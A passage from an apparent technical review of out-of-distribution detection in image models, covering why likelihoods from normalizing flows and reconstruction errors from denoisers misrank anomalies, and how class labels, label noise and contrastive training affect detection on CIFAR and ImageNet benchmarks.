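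Common masks hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every masked pixel has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing predicted the masked pixels of handwritten digits just as well as those of clothing. Simple images with large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict, which would explain the link with complexity.

Masking a whole half of the image did not solve the problem. The first layer couldn't predict the bottom half from the top, but it stored information about the top half in the bottom half. The next layer used that information to restore the top half almost perfectly. The flow did this even for digits, which were not in its training data.

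Kirichenko and colleagues then narrowed the small networks so that they could not just copy pixels through. With this change, the clothing model gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits. In a model of celebrity faces, the same change narrowed the difference, but house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods than faces. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the effect. Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, however, because PixelCNN has none and fails in the same way. Like the models with coupling layers, it tends to predict pixels from their surroundings.

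They also trained flows on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73, and the flows trained on features of faces or of house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. The features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixel data, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. They did not test CIFAR-100 as the anomalies.

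Maximum likelihood does little to prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density p and any finite set of anomalies, another density has the same values as p at every training image and arbitrarily high values at the anomalies. The proof keeps p unchanged in tiny regions around the training images and moves the remaining probability to tiny regions around the anomalies. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one a model learns.

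### Features that all natural images share

If a flow mostly learns how neighbouring pixels relate, its training set should have little effect on how it ranks images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and the Tiny Images collection, then compared how they ranked the same images. The rank correlation exceeded 0.96 for every pair of models, so even the model trained on house numbers ordered the images almost exactly as the CIFAR-10 model did.

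Much simpler calculations ranked images similarly to Glow's likelihood. A score based only on how far each pixel lies from the average of its neighbours had a rank correlation above 0.83 with that likelihood. For a Glow model limited to 8-by-8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95.

They also used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to combine the amplitudes (how strong each wave is) of one image with the phases (where each wave falls) of another. A mixed image looks much more like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

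A worse density model can be a better anomaly detector. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The new model fit Fashion-MNIST images less well, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from handwritten digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

These results explain the inversion well, but a further experiment shows that they explain only part of the failure on near anomalies. The likelihood of a Glow model is a sum of contributions from its three scales. The coarsest scale's contribution is a small part of the total, but it differs most between models. Its average correlation across training sets was 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues used this contribution alone as the score, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

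| Anomalies | Full likelihood | Coarsest scale only |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.088 | 0.929 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.600 |

Removing the finer scales almost solves the problem of house numbers, but CIFAR-100 remains hard, so interference from pixel detail doesn't fully explain the failure. The coarsest scale affects which object appears, yet its density doesn't separate ten known classes from a hundred new ones. One likely reason is that pose, background and colour also vary at this scale, and they contribute to the density whether or not they distinguish the classes. This would be a smaller version of the earlier Gaussian example, where the irrelevant coordinates hid the relevant one.

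### High density, little probability

A CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers high likelihoods but never generates one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a thin enough region can have extremely high density and still almost never produce a sample.

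Their example is a model in three dimensions with two Gaussian components. The ID component has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third, so it resembles a flat sheet. The OOD component has σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it resembles a thread, and its weight is a very small δ. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

p(OOD centre) / p(ID centre) = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

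With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the density is ten times higher at the OOD centre than at the in-distribution centre, although the model draws only one sample in a thousand from the OOD component.

The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which the data vary near it. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images, such as house numbers, have a lower local intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10 images. A low-dimensional region can have high density but so little volume that the model almost never generates samples from it. If the anomalies had a higher dimension than the training data, high density would come with a large volume, and the model would generate them. This explains why only simpler data receive higher densities than the training data. The argument explains how a good model can contain such a region, but not why house numbers should fall in it.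 To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local pixel structure that flows learn.

Nalisnick and colleagues had given a related but cruder account. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. The team tested this by moving the pixels of CIFAR-10 images towards mid-grey, and the images' likelihood rose.

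This suggests that the most likely images are unlike typical ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether likelihoods are typical of in-distribution data, neither too low nor too high. This test catches house numbers whose likelihood is unusually high, but it cannot help when the two datasets have almost the same distribution of likelihoods, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do. The geometric account has a similar limit. A detector gains little by checking intrinsic dimension, because it should be about the same for CIFAR-100 photographs as for CIFAR-10 photographs.

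### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection, because the density of an input depends on the coordinates that describe it. If u is a one-to-one function of x, the densities are related by

p(u) = p(x) / |du/dx|

Suppose an input is a single brightness x between 0 and 1, with ID density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3, so the darker input looks more anomalous. Recording u = x⁴ instead loses no information, but the density becomes 1/(2x²), which reverses the ranking: the brighter input now has density 0.6 and the darker one 5.6. With u = x², every input has density 1, so likelihood gives no ranking. The ratio q/p for each input is the same in all three encodings.

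The argument does not apply to anomalies strictly outside the ID support, because an input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. It also does not apply directly to digital images, which have a finite number of possible values, each with a probability that stays the same if we rename the values. But that probability depends on how the camera and file format divided brightness into levels, which is similar to a choice of coordinates. The argument does not predict how badly pixel likelihoods perform, since it would apply equally to coordinates in which likelihoods worked well. It does show that improving the density model is not enough by itself, and that a description of the image better suited to the task might help.

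### Why reconstruction error fails too

Reconstruction error doesn't use the likelihood, but it has a similar weakness. *DUO* (Javid et al.) shows that even a perfect denoiser can restore anomalies better than in-distribution images.

Let D_p(x_t) be the best possible denoiser for ID data. Given a noisy image x_t, it returns the average of the ID images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how probable each is. Let D_q(x_t) be the best denoiser for the anomalies. The detector has only D_p, and its error on an anomaly x splits into two parts:

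x − D_p(x_t) = (x − D_q(x_t)) + (D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t))

After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because D_q(x_t) is the average of x given x_t. Subtracting the average error on ID images gives the gap on which the detector relies:

gap = [E_q‖x − D_q(x_t)‖² − E_p‖x − D_p(x_t)‖²] + E_q‖D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t)‖²

The bracket compares how hard anomalies and ID images are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, and is negative when anomalies are easier. The last term, which is never negative, measures how much the two denoisers disagree. Javid and colleagues call it score mismatch because it is proportional to the squared difference between the two distributions' scores, the gradients of their log-densities. If anomalies are easy enough to denoise, the bracket outweighs the mismatch, and the detector rates them as more normal than ID images.

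They measured both terms with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ID data, using a second denoiser for house numbers. House numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of that advantage, so their average error stayed below that of the ID images. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3 per cent of the observed gap, which supports the explanation even though trained denoisers only approximate ideal ones.

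This contradicts *EigenScore*, which claims that the denoising error is guaranteed to be larger on average for anomalies than for ID data. The inequality behind that claim compares two denoisers on the same images. It guarantees that D_p restores anomalies no better than D_q does, so the mismatch cannot be negative. But a detector compares anomalies with ID images, and the inequality does not show whether anomalies are harder to restore.

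For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, both terms are probably small. The photographs in the two sets should be about equally hard to denoise, and models trained on each set will behave almost alike if denoisers resemble flows in this respect. The results for DDPM-OOD on this pair fit this expectation, with Heng and colleagues reporting an AUROC of 0.536 and Javid and colleagues 0.618.

### Anomalies midway between two ID sheets

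Anomalies can be easier to restore than ID data without being simpler. In another example from *DUO*, the ID data lie on two parallel sheets, at +m and −m along one direction, and the anomalies lie on a third sheet midway between them, at 0. All three sheets have the same dimension and the same variation within the sheet, and differ only in their position along that direction.

With a lot of noise, the input carries little information about which ID sheet it came from, so the denoiser returns a point near the middle of the two sheets. Along the direction between the sheets, the squared error is then close to m² for ID inputs and close to zero for anomalies. With little noise, the denoiser returns each ID input to its own sheet and moves most anomalies to one of the two sheets, so anomalies have the larger error. According to the formulas in *DUO*, the crossover occurs when the distance between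 the sheets is about 2.1 times the standard deviation of the noise. When the noise is larger relative to that distance, reconstruction error ranks the anomalies as more normal than the ID data.

If the sheets represent two known classes, such as horses and deer, the anomalies are like a new animal that shares features with both. We don't know whether CIFAR-100 images lie between CIFAR-10 classes in this way. But the example shows a risk of adding more noise to make reconstruction depend less on fine detail. The noise can also make the denoiser average over the known classes, and it will then reconstruct an anomaly close to that average almost unchanged.

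## Why does training on class labels help, and where does it fail?

In the appendix that reports DiffPath's near-OOD results, Heng and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap. They argue that training a classifier makes a network learn fine-grained features specific to each ID class, and that detecting near anomalies needs such features. A generative model only has to give the data as a whole a high likelihood, so its training does not explicitly reward learning subtle differences between classes.

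They proposed this hypothesis after getting mixed results and did not test it. It also fits only half of those results. If class-specific features were crucial, labels for 200 ImageNet classes should have given the classifiers a clear lead over DiffPath, but DiffPath did about as well. The hypothesis is still worth taking seriously because the mathematics of classification training partly supports it.

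### What the classification loss rewards

A classifier usually trains on the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where y is the correct class of image x. With a softmax output, the derivative of this loss with respect to the features f(x) is

∂L/∂f = Σ_c p(c|x) (w_c − w_y)

where w_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c. Each training step moves f(x) in the opposite direction, towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the others. The push away from each wrong class is proportional to the probability that the network gave it.

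Suppose the network gives a photograph of a horse a probability of 0.60 for "horse", 0.39 for "deer" and 0.01 for "truck". The term for deer then has 39 times the weight of the term for truck. Once the network has learned the easy distinctions, most of the remaining loss comes from classes that look alike, so training concentrates on the details that separate them. This example illustrates what Heng and colleagues propose.

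At the same time, the horse weight vector moves towards f(x) and the deer weight vector moves away from it. Over many images of horses and deer, the effects of features that both animals share largely cancel, while the effects of features that differ accumulate. Larger differences between the weight vectors then push the features apart more strongly, so training amplifies whatever separates the classes. A classifier is trained solely to predict the class, which makes up only a tiny part of a density model's objective.

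The derivative also shows two limits of training on labels. Every push lies along a difference between two weight vectors, and ten classes have only nine independent differences. The last inner layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so at any moment the labels push directly along at most nine of 512 directions. The pushes also shrink as the network gives the correct class more probability, because their combined weight is 1 − p(y|x). If fur is enough to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks with 99 per cent confidence, only weak pushes remain to make the network learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

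*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for linear classifiers. It assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, and it calls the directions in which the class averages differ the semantic difference space. Training shrinks the classifier's weights to zero in every other direction, because weights there only add noise to the logits, which raises the average loss, and because weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) also pulls them towards zero. A new class that differs from a known one only in those other directions therefore gets the same distribution of outputs as the known class.

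Their proof has a gap. It assumes that raising an input always raises the probability of any class with a positive weight on it, which fails if other classes have larger weights on the same input. However, for irrelevant coordinates with an average of zero, the noise argument alone gives the same conclusion.

Long and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear models, where sensitivity to irrelevant inputs falls to zero as the loss does. They assume that the inputs are independent and that the model's slope is constant within a region, and they present the extension as conceptual support rather than a full account of deep networks. A real network can therefore discard information it doesn't need to tell its classes apart, but it may keep some of it.

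### An example with two classes

A small example shows which anomalies such a classifier would catch. Suppose the ID data contain two equally common classes. A coordinate s follows N(−3, 1) in the first class and N(3, 1) in the second. Another 3,071 coordinates follow N(0, 1) in both, so they are irrelevant to the class. The ideal classifier uses only s:

p(second class | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6s))

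This probability is 0.99999998 at s = 3 and 0.5 at s = 0. Because 0.5 is the least confident output possible, the maximum softmax probability flags an anomaly at s = 0.

If an input has s = 3 and a value of 10 in one of the irrelevant coordinates, the classifier is just as confident as before, even though ID inputs are unlikely to have such a value. No confidence threshold can therefore separate this anomaly from an ordinary member of the second class.

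The classifier can also miss an anomaly that differs in s. At s = 6, beyond the second class, it is even more confident than at s = 3, the centre of that class. A detector that measures the distance from s to the nearer class centre would catch this anomaly, because 6 is three standard deviations from 3.

The table gives the AUROC for a new class of each kind. Each new class has unit variance, like the ID classes. The last column uses the exact ID density over all 3,072 coordinates.

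| New class | Maximum softmax probability | Distance to nearer class centre along s | Exact ID likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the known classes (s around 0) | 0.967 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Beyond a known class (s around 6) | 0.017 | 0.967 | 0.53 |
| Usual s, irrelevant coordinate around 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.81 |

The classifier learns from the labels which coordinate to use, so it detects a new class much better than the likelihood does when the class differs in that coordinate. When the new class differs only in other coordinates, the classifier cannot detect it, and the likelihood does better if the shift is large enough.

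### Do more accurate classifiers detect new classes better?

If features that separate the known classes also reveal new ones, better classifiers should be better detectors. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition*, named for the task of sorting inputs into known classes while flagging those from new ones.

They first trained a small convolutional network in three ways on several datasets, holding out some classes as anomalies. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the held-out ones. But this figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy to classify, and novel digits are easy to detect. Such differences between datasets would produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference within any one dataset.

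Their ImageNet experiment is more informative because it keeps the data fixed. They measured how far each candidate class is from the ImageNet-1K classes in ImageNet's tree of categories, then built an easy set from the most distant classes and a hard set from the closest. SSB-hard comes from this hard set. Across several architectures, accuracy correlated with AUROC at 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. The stronger correlation on the hard set across architectures fits the idea that class features matter most for near anomalies.

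Vaze and colleagues also improved the training with longer schedules, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value. On CIFAR-10 with four classes held out, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from a previously published 0.677 to 0.901. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 new ones, it rose from 0.577 to 0.827.

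They then trained a classifier on 100 species of birds and tested it on species it had not seen. Since everything in the dataset is a bird, the detector could not succeed just by recognising an unfamiliar kind of object. The maximum logit scored 0.883 on new species that shared few visible attributes, such as bill shape or breast colour, with the known ones, and 0.793 on new species that shared many. Fine-grained labels can evidently produce features that reveal fine-grained novelty, although detection gets harder the more the new species resemble the known ones.

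Their theoretical explanation is less convincing because it relies on calibration, which only concerns inputs from the ID distribution. A classifier that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate models are probably better calibrated, and that low confidence from these models is therefore a better sign of a new class. But the classifier in the two-class example is perfectly calibrated and still gives the wrong answer at s = 6 with almost total confidence.

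Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC without improving the classifier's response to anomalies. A classifier is usually less confident about the ID images it gets wrong, and these are hard to tell from anomalies. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 for anomalies against correctly classified ID images, and 0.5 for anomalies against misclassified ones. At 80 per cent accuracy the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and at 90 per cent it is 0.86. Krumpl and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed this kind of explanation for the link between accuracy and AUROC.

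In their own comparison of ResNet-50 training recipes, detection improved with accuracy only up to the accuracy of the original recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall. Many of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which protects against deliberately altered images but somewhat lowers accuracy, so part of the initial rise may reflect that method. The rise also depended on the detection score, and was steep for the maximum softmax probability but modest for nearest-neighbour distance.

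Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 54 pretrained models. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy among weak and middling models, but varied much more above about 75 per cent accuracy. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected anomalies far better than others of the same accuracy, probably because the test anomalies came from ImageNet-21K. In both studies, accuracy predicted detection well only up to a point. Beyond that point, a training recipe can make a model better at telling known classes apart without making it better at detecting new ones.

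### Changing the labels but not the images

All the networks in these comparisons were trained on class labels, so the results are indirect evidence about what labels contribute. A better experiment would keep the images fixed and change only the labels, but few such experiments exist.

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares training with and without labels. Its theory treats images as points in a network. Without labels, two images are strongly linked if they are likely to be altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped or blurred versions. Labels add links between all images of the same class. The features come from the main patterns in these links, which a neural network can learn by placing linked images close together and others far apart.

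There is a proven lower bound on how much labels reduce the error of a linear classifier that separates in-distribution (ID) features from out-of-distribution (OOD) features. The benefit is greatest when the anomalies have strong links to the ID data, as near anomalies do, and when the ID images have few links to one another without labels. For example, a model trained on images of Ragdoll and Sphynx cats may need labels to separate them from a Scottish Fold, but it can probably separate them from a dog without labels.

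With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, adding labels improved AUROC by 12.3 per cent on near anomalies and 6.06 per cent on far ones, as the fine-grained hypothesis predicts. An important limitation of the theory is that its linear classifier learns from examples of the anomalies, so it tests whether the features contain the difference but not whether a detector trained only on ID data would find it.

Long and colleagues changed what the labels described instead of removing them. They used DomainNet, in which every image is labeled with both the object it shows and its style, or domain, such as painting or clip art. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch twice on the same images, which covered 300 objects in five domains, once to classify the object and once to classify the domain. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability.

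| What is new in the anomalies | Trained on 300 object labels | Trained on 5 domain labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 new objects, familiar domains | 0.751 | 0.514 |
| Quick drawings, familiar objects | 0.804 | 0.948 |
| Infographics, familiar objects | 0.762 | 0.824 |
| Clip art, familiar objects | 0.530 | 0.845 |

A network trained to name domains could not detect new objects, although it had seen all 300 known objects. All fifteen detectors that Long and colleagues tried on it scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Having only five domain labels can't fully explain this failure, because training on those five labels worked better than training on the 300 object labels when the domain was new.

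Matching labels help less consistently when the anomalies come from new domains. With quick drawings as the anomalies, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.880 on the network trained on objects and 0.539 on the one trained on domains, with large variation between runs. Even with matching labels, detection can be poor if the anomaly score doesn't suit the features.

The object-trained network also tended to flag new domains more reliably when it classified their contents less accurately. Its accuracy was 14.5 per cent on quick drawings, with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 21.9 per cent and 0.762 on infographics, and 61.7 per cent and 0.530 on clip art. The low AUROC on clip art is desirable if the classifier is meant to recognise a dog in any style.

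Detection also depends on how fine the labels are. Long and colleagues merged the ImageNet-1K labels into their parent categories and retrained on the same images. The best detector's AUROC fell on each of the OOD sets they tested, and so did the AUROC of a linear classifier trained to separate ID features from OOD features. With coarser labels, the features apparently contained less of the information needed to separate the two.

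In a related experiment, one network learned 100 ImageNet dog breeds as separate classes, while another learned them as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. On new breeds, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.740 with separate labels and 0.514 with the merged label. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, but it is weaker evidence because the second network also trained on pictures of other objects.

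Finer labels do not always produce a better classifier. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compared networks on a task with two broad classes, each made up of four narrower ones. Training on the narrow labels gave higher accuracy on the broad classes when the dataset was small, but training directly on the broad labels worked better with more data. The study did not measure anomaly detection, so it does not contradict Long and colleagues, but it is another reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of how much useful detail the features hold.

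None of these studies varied the CIFAR-10 training labels and tested on CIFAR-100. One could merge the ten classes into "animal" and "vehicle" and retrain the same network on the same 50,000 images. If AUROC stayed near 0.9, fine-grained class features would be a poor explanation for the classifiers' success on this pair of datasets.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

The strongest objection to classifier-based detection comes from Li and colleagues, who argue that its failures follow from its design. A detector should estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Logit-based scores instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the input looks in features that training selected for telling the known classes apart.

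One experiment shows how features can fail. A ResNet-18 trained on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified them with 95 per cent accuracy. But the features it produced for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

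Even when the features contain the difference, the detector may not pick out the part of them that shows it. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and computed the principal components of their features, the directions in which the features vary most. For each set of anomalies, they kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing that number required having the anomalies in advance, and the components that worked best for one set made detection worse on others.

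Scores based on logits have further problems, because a classifier can be unsure how to label an ID image and confident about how to label an anomaly. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these ID images with the anomalies in ImageNet-OOD, AUROC fell to around 0.6.

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an anomaly. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many dogs "truck" with as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Large models make similar mistakes. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95 per cent of ID images missed an average of 66.5 per cent of anomalies.

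Several proposed remedies don't fix the problem, including measuring how much models that fit the training data disagree with each other. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as the ID data grow, even though new classes remain just as possible. In their test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

Another remedy is to train with an extra class for anomalies. In one experiment, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines was trained with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anomalies. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

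### How much of the objection survives?

No published paper seems to answer Li and colleagues directly, but other results allow a partial reply. Classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 reach near-OOD AUROCs of about 0.9, so an indirect measure can still be useful. If the scores of ID images and anomalies followed normal curves of equal width, the miss rate of 66.5 per cent would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.81, which is poor for a safety system but far better than guessing.

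Their clearest demonstrations use classifiers with two or three classes. Such a classifier needs to learn very few distinctions, so a new object can easily fall on the same side of them as a known class. With more classes, an anomaly passes as normal only if it matches one of them along many directions at once.

For example, Long and colleagues' network for dog breeds learned only the differences between breeds, yet its maximum softmax probability detected objects that were not dogs with an AUROC of 0.952. These objects presumably lacked the features of any particular breed, so they ended up between the classes, like the anomaly at s = 0. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone using a classifier as a detector pretrain it on many classes.

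Trained networks also keep more information than the theory requires. Long and colleagues took a standard network trained on ImageNet-1K and fitted a linear classifier on its features to separate ID images from anomalies, using half of each OOD set for training. On the other half, the classifier scored 0.968 on SSB-hard and 0.936 on NINCO, while the best ordinary detectors on the same network scored 0.772 and 0.852. Much of the difficulty, especially on SSB-hard, is finding the direction in feature space that separates the anomalies without having examples of them.

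These high scores warrant some caution because the linear classifier could have learned to recognise the particular new classes, or even traces of how their files were processed. It also separated ImageNet images from noisy and blurred copies with an AUROC of 0.987, so training had evidently preserved features that classification does not need, contrary to the strict version of the theory.

The objection also applies to generative models, because likelihood is only an indirect measure too. Li and colleagues scored images using the training loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The score failed badly on photographs of textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images.

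High accuracy on the known classes still doesn't guarantee that a detector will notice a new one, and collecting more images of the same classes may not help.

### When label-trained features should help

Features learned from class labels should help detect a new class when it differs from the known classes along the directions that separate them. The anomaly score must also respond to that difference. A low top probability reveals an input that lies between two classes, but detecting an input that lies beyond one of them may require a score based on distance in feature space.

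CIFAR-10 meets the first condition better than one might expect from its ten broad labels, because it contains pairs of similar classes. To separate cats from dogs, deer from horses, and cars from trucks, a classifier has to learn details of heads, legs and bodywork. A camel from CIFAR-100 probably differs from both deer and horses in some of these details. An unfamiliar breed of dog is harder to detect because CIFAR-10 gives all dogs the same label, so training rewards the network for ignoring differences between breeds. Long and colleagues argue that such a breed should not count as OOD for a CIFAR-10 model. If a user needs to detect new breeds, the training labels should distinguish the known ones.

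## Can unlabelled training replace class labels?

A classifier-based detector needs ID data that someone has sorted into at least two classes. With only one class, the softmax has a single term, so the network assigns that class a probability of 1 for every image. The loss is zero from the start, and training changes nothing. A factory with thousands of photographs of defect-free parts and no useful way to divide them has this problem, as does a hospital with a collection of normal scans. Both could still train an unconditional generative model, which needs only the images.

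However, the classifiers compared so far differ from the generative models in their training task as well as their use of labels. They learn to tell images apart rather than to model all of the images' content. A network can also learn to tell images apart without labels, so researchers can test how much of the classifiers' advantage comes from the labels.

### What wrong labels do to a detector

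Labels take effort to collect, and they also contain mistakes made by annotators. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on correct and faulty labels and applied 20 detectors to each. For CIFAR-10 they used an existing re-annotation in which three people labelled every training image. A majority vote of the three is wrong for 9 per cent of the images, and one annotator picked at random is wrong for 17 per cent. Using a wrong label whenever at least one of the three people gave one raises the error rate to 40 per cent.

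When only 9 per cent of the labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5 per cent. The table shows the best result for each of three detectors across all the networks. The last detector compares correlations between features at several layers with the range found in the ID data.

| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Feature correlations |
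|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| 9% | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| 17% | 0.851 | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.886 |

Much of the loss in detection performance comes from ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which become more common as the labels get worse. The maximum softmax probability distinguished these images from anomalies about as well as chance (a median AUROC of about 0.5), regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6 on the misclassified images, and all four use the network's features, either alone or with its outputs.

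The pattern of labelling errors matters as well as their number. At the same error rate, random errors reduced AUROC more than human errors did, although classification accuracy was about the same with both. People tend to confuse particular classes and mislabel ambiguous pictures. A classifier can learn to be unsure about those cases and stay confident about the rest, whereas random errors lower its confidence everywhere.

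The anomalies in these tests were mostly far ones, such as house numbers and satellite pictures. In a harder test, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained networks on half the classes in datasets of bird species and aircraft models, and used the other half as anomalies. AUROC moved towards 0.5 as they added label errors and as the anomalous classes became more similar to the training classes. They did not train an unlabelled network on the same images, so we don't know how many errors would make the labels useless.

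### Contrastive training

The main way to learn discriminative features without labels is contrastive training. *CSI*, the 2020 paper that exposed the resizing artefacts in older test sets, builds its detector on a standard version called SimCLR. Each training step takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, mirroring, colour changes and conversion to grey. The network turns every copy into a feature vector z. Training then pulls the two copies of the same image together and pushes them away from all the others, using the loss

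L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z, z_j)/τ) ]

Here z⁺ is the other copy of the same image, and the sum runs over z⁺ and the copies of all the other images. Sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

This is the classifier's cross-entropy loss with images in place of classes. Suppose a copy of a horse photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.7 to another horse and 0.1 to a truck. With τ = 0.5, the softmax gives these probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, so the push away from the other horse is about three times as strong as the push away from the truck. Contrastive training, like a classifier's, concentrates on images that are easy to confuse, but it pushes the two horses apart, whereas a classifier would pull them together.

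The alterations do part of the job of labels, because they determine what the network learns to ignore. If two copies of an image differ in colour, the network has to match them using other features. *CSI* tested this by using each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the only ID class and the other nine as anomalies. Plain SimCLR had an average AUROC of 0.879, which fell to 0.557 without cropping and to 0.788 without the colour changes.

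Detection depends heavily on how training treats rotated images. When training treated rotated copies as the same image, the average AUROC fell to 0.765. *CSI* instead treats an image rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a different image, pushes it away from the original, and also trains the network to predict the rotation. With a score that combines both tasks, the average rose to 0.943. The same method made detection worse on surface textures, which have no right way up. Choosing the alterations therefore requires some knowledge of the data, even without labels.

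An ordinary classifier can't be used in these one-class tests because they have no class labels. Two older detectors based on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, averaged 0.618 and 0.657 on them. So a network trained to tell images apart can do far better than some generative models, even without class labels.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with and without labels

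*CSI* also trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, with and without their labels, and used CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. All the detectors in the table use a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

| Training | Class labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting rotations | No | 0.790 |
| CSI | No | 0.892 |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 0.858 |
| Contrastive, with images of the same class pulled together | Yes | 0.886 |
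| CSI | Yes | 0.905 |
| CSI, averaged over four rotations | Yes | 0.922 |

Unlabelled CSI beats the ordinary classifier, but the comparison favours CSI because the two networks are scored differently. All the labelled networks use the maximum softmax probability, which is not the best score for a classifier. The unlabelled network uses a score designed for it, based on the similarity to the nearest training image and the length of the feature vector. The closest comparison is between 0.892 without labels and 0.922 with them, because both scores combine four rotations of the test image. Labels add 0.030 in this comparison, although the scores still differ in other ways.

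A year later, *SSD* (2021) reported that an unlabelled contrastive detector performed about as well as supervised ones on four datasets, and sometimes better. The detector scores an image by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from those of the training images. Adding ID labels improved detection further.

Du and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in an appendix to their work on ID labels. They trained a ResNet-18 with a contrastive loss, once with labels and once without, and used the same nearest-neighbour score for both. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, labels raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.909. With the datasets swapped, AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.743.

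In their main results, labels seemed to help much more with near anomalies than with far ones, but the difference is smaller in the nearest-neighbour results. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, labels raised AUROC by an average of 0.078 on the five far sets and 0.090 on the near sets. With CIFAR-100, the average gains were 0.124 and 0.157. Labels lowered AUROC in one case, from 0.939 to 0.863 on house numbers with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

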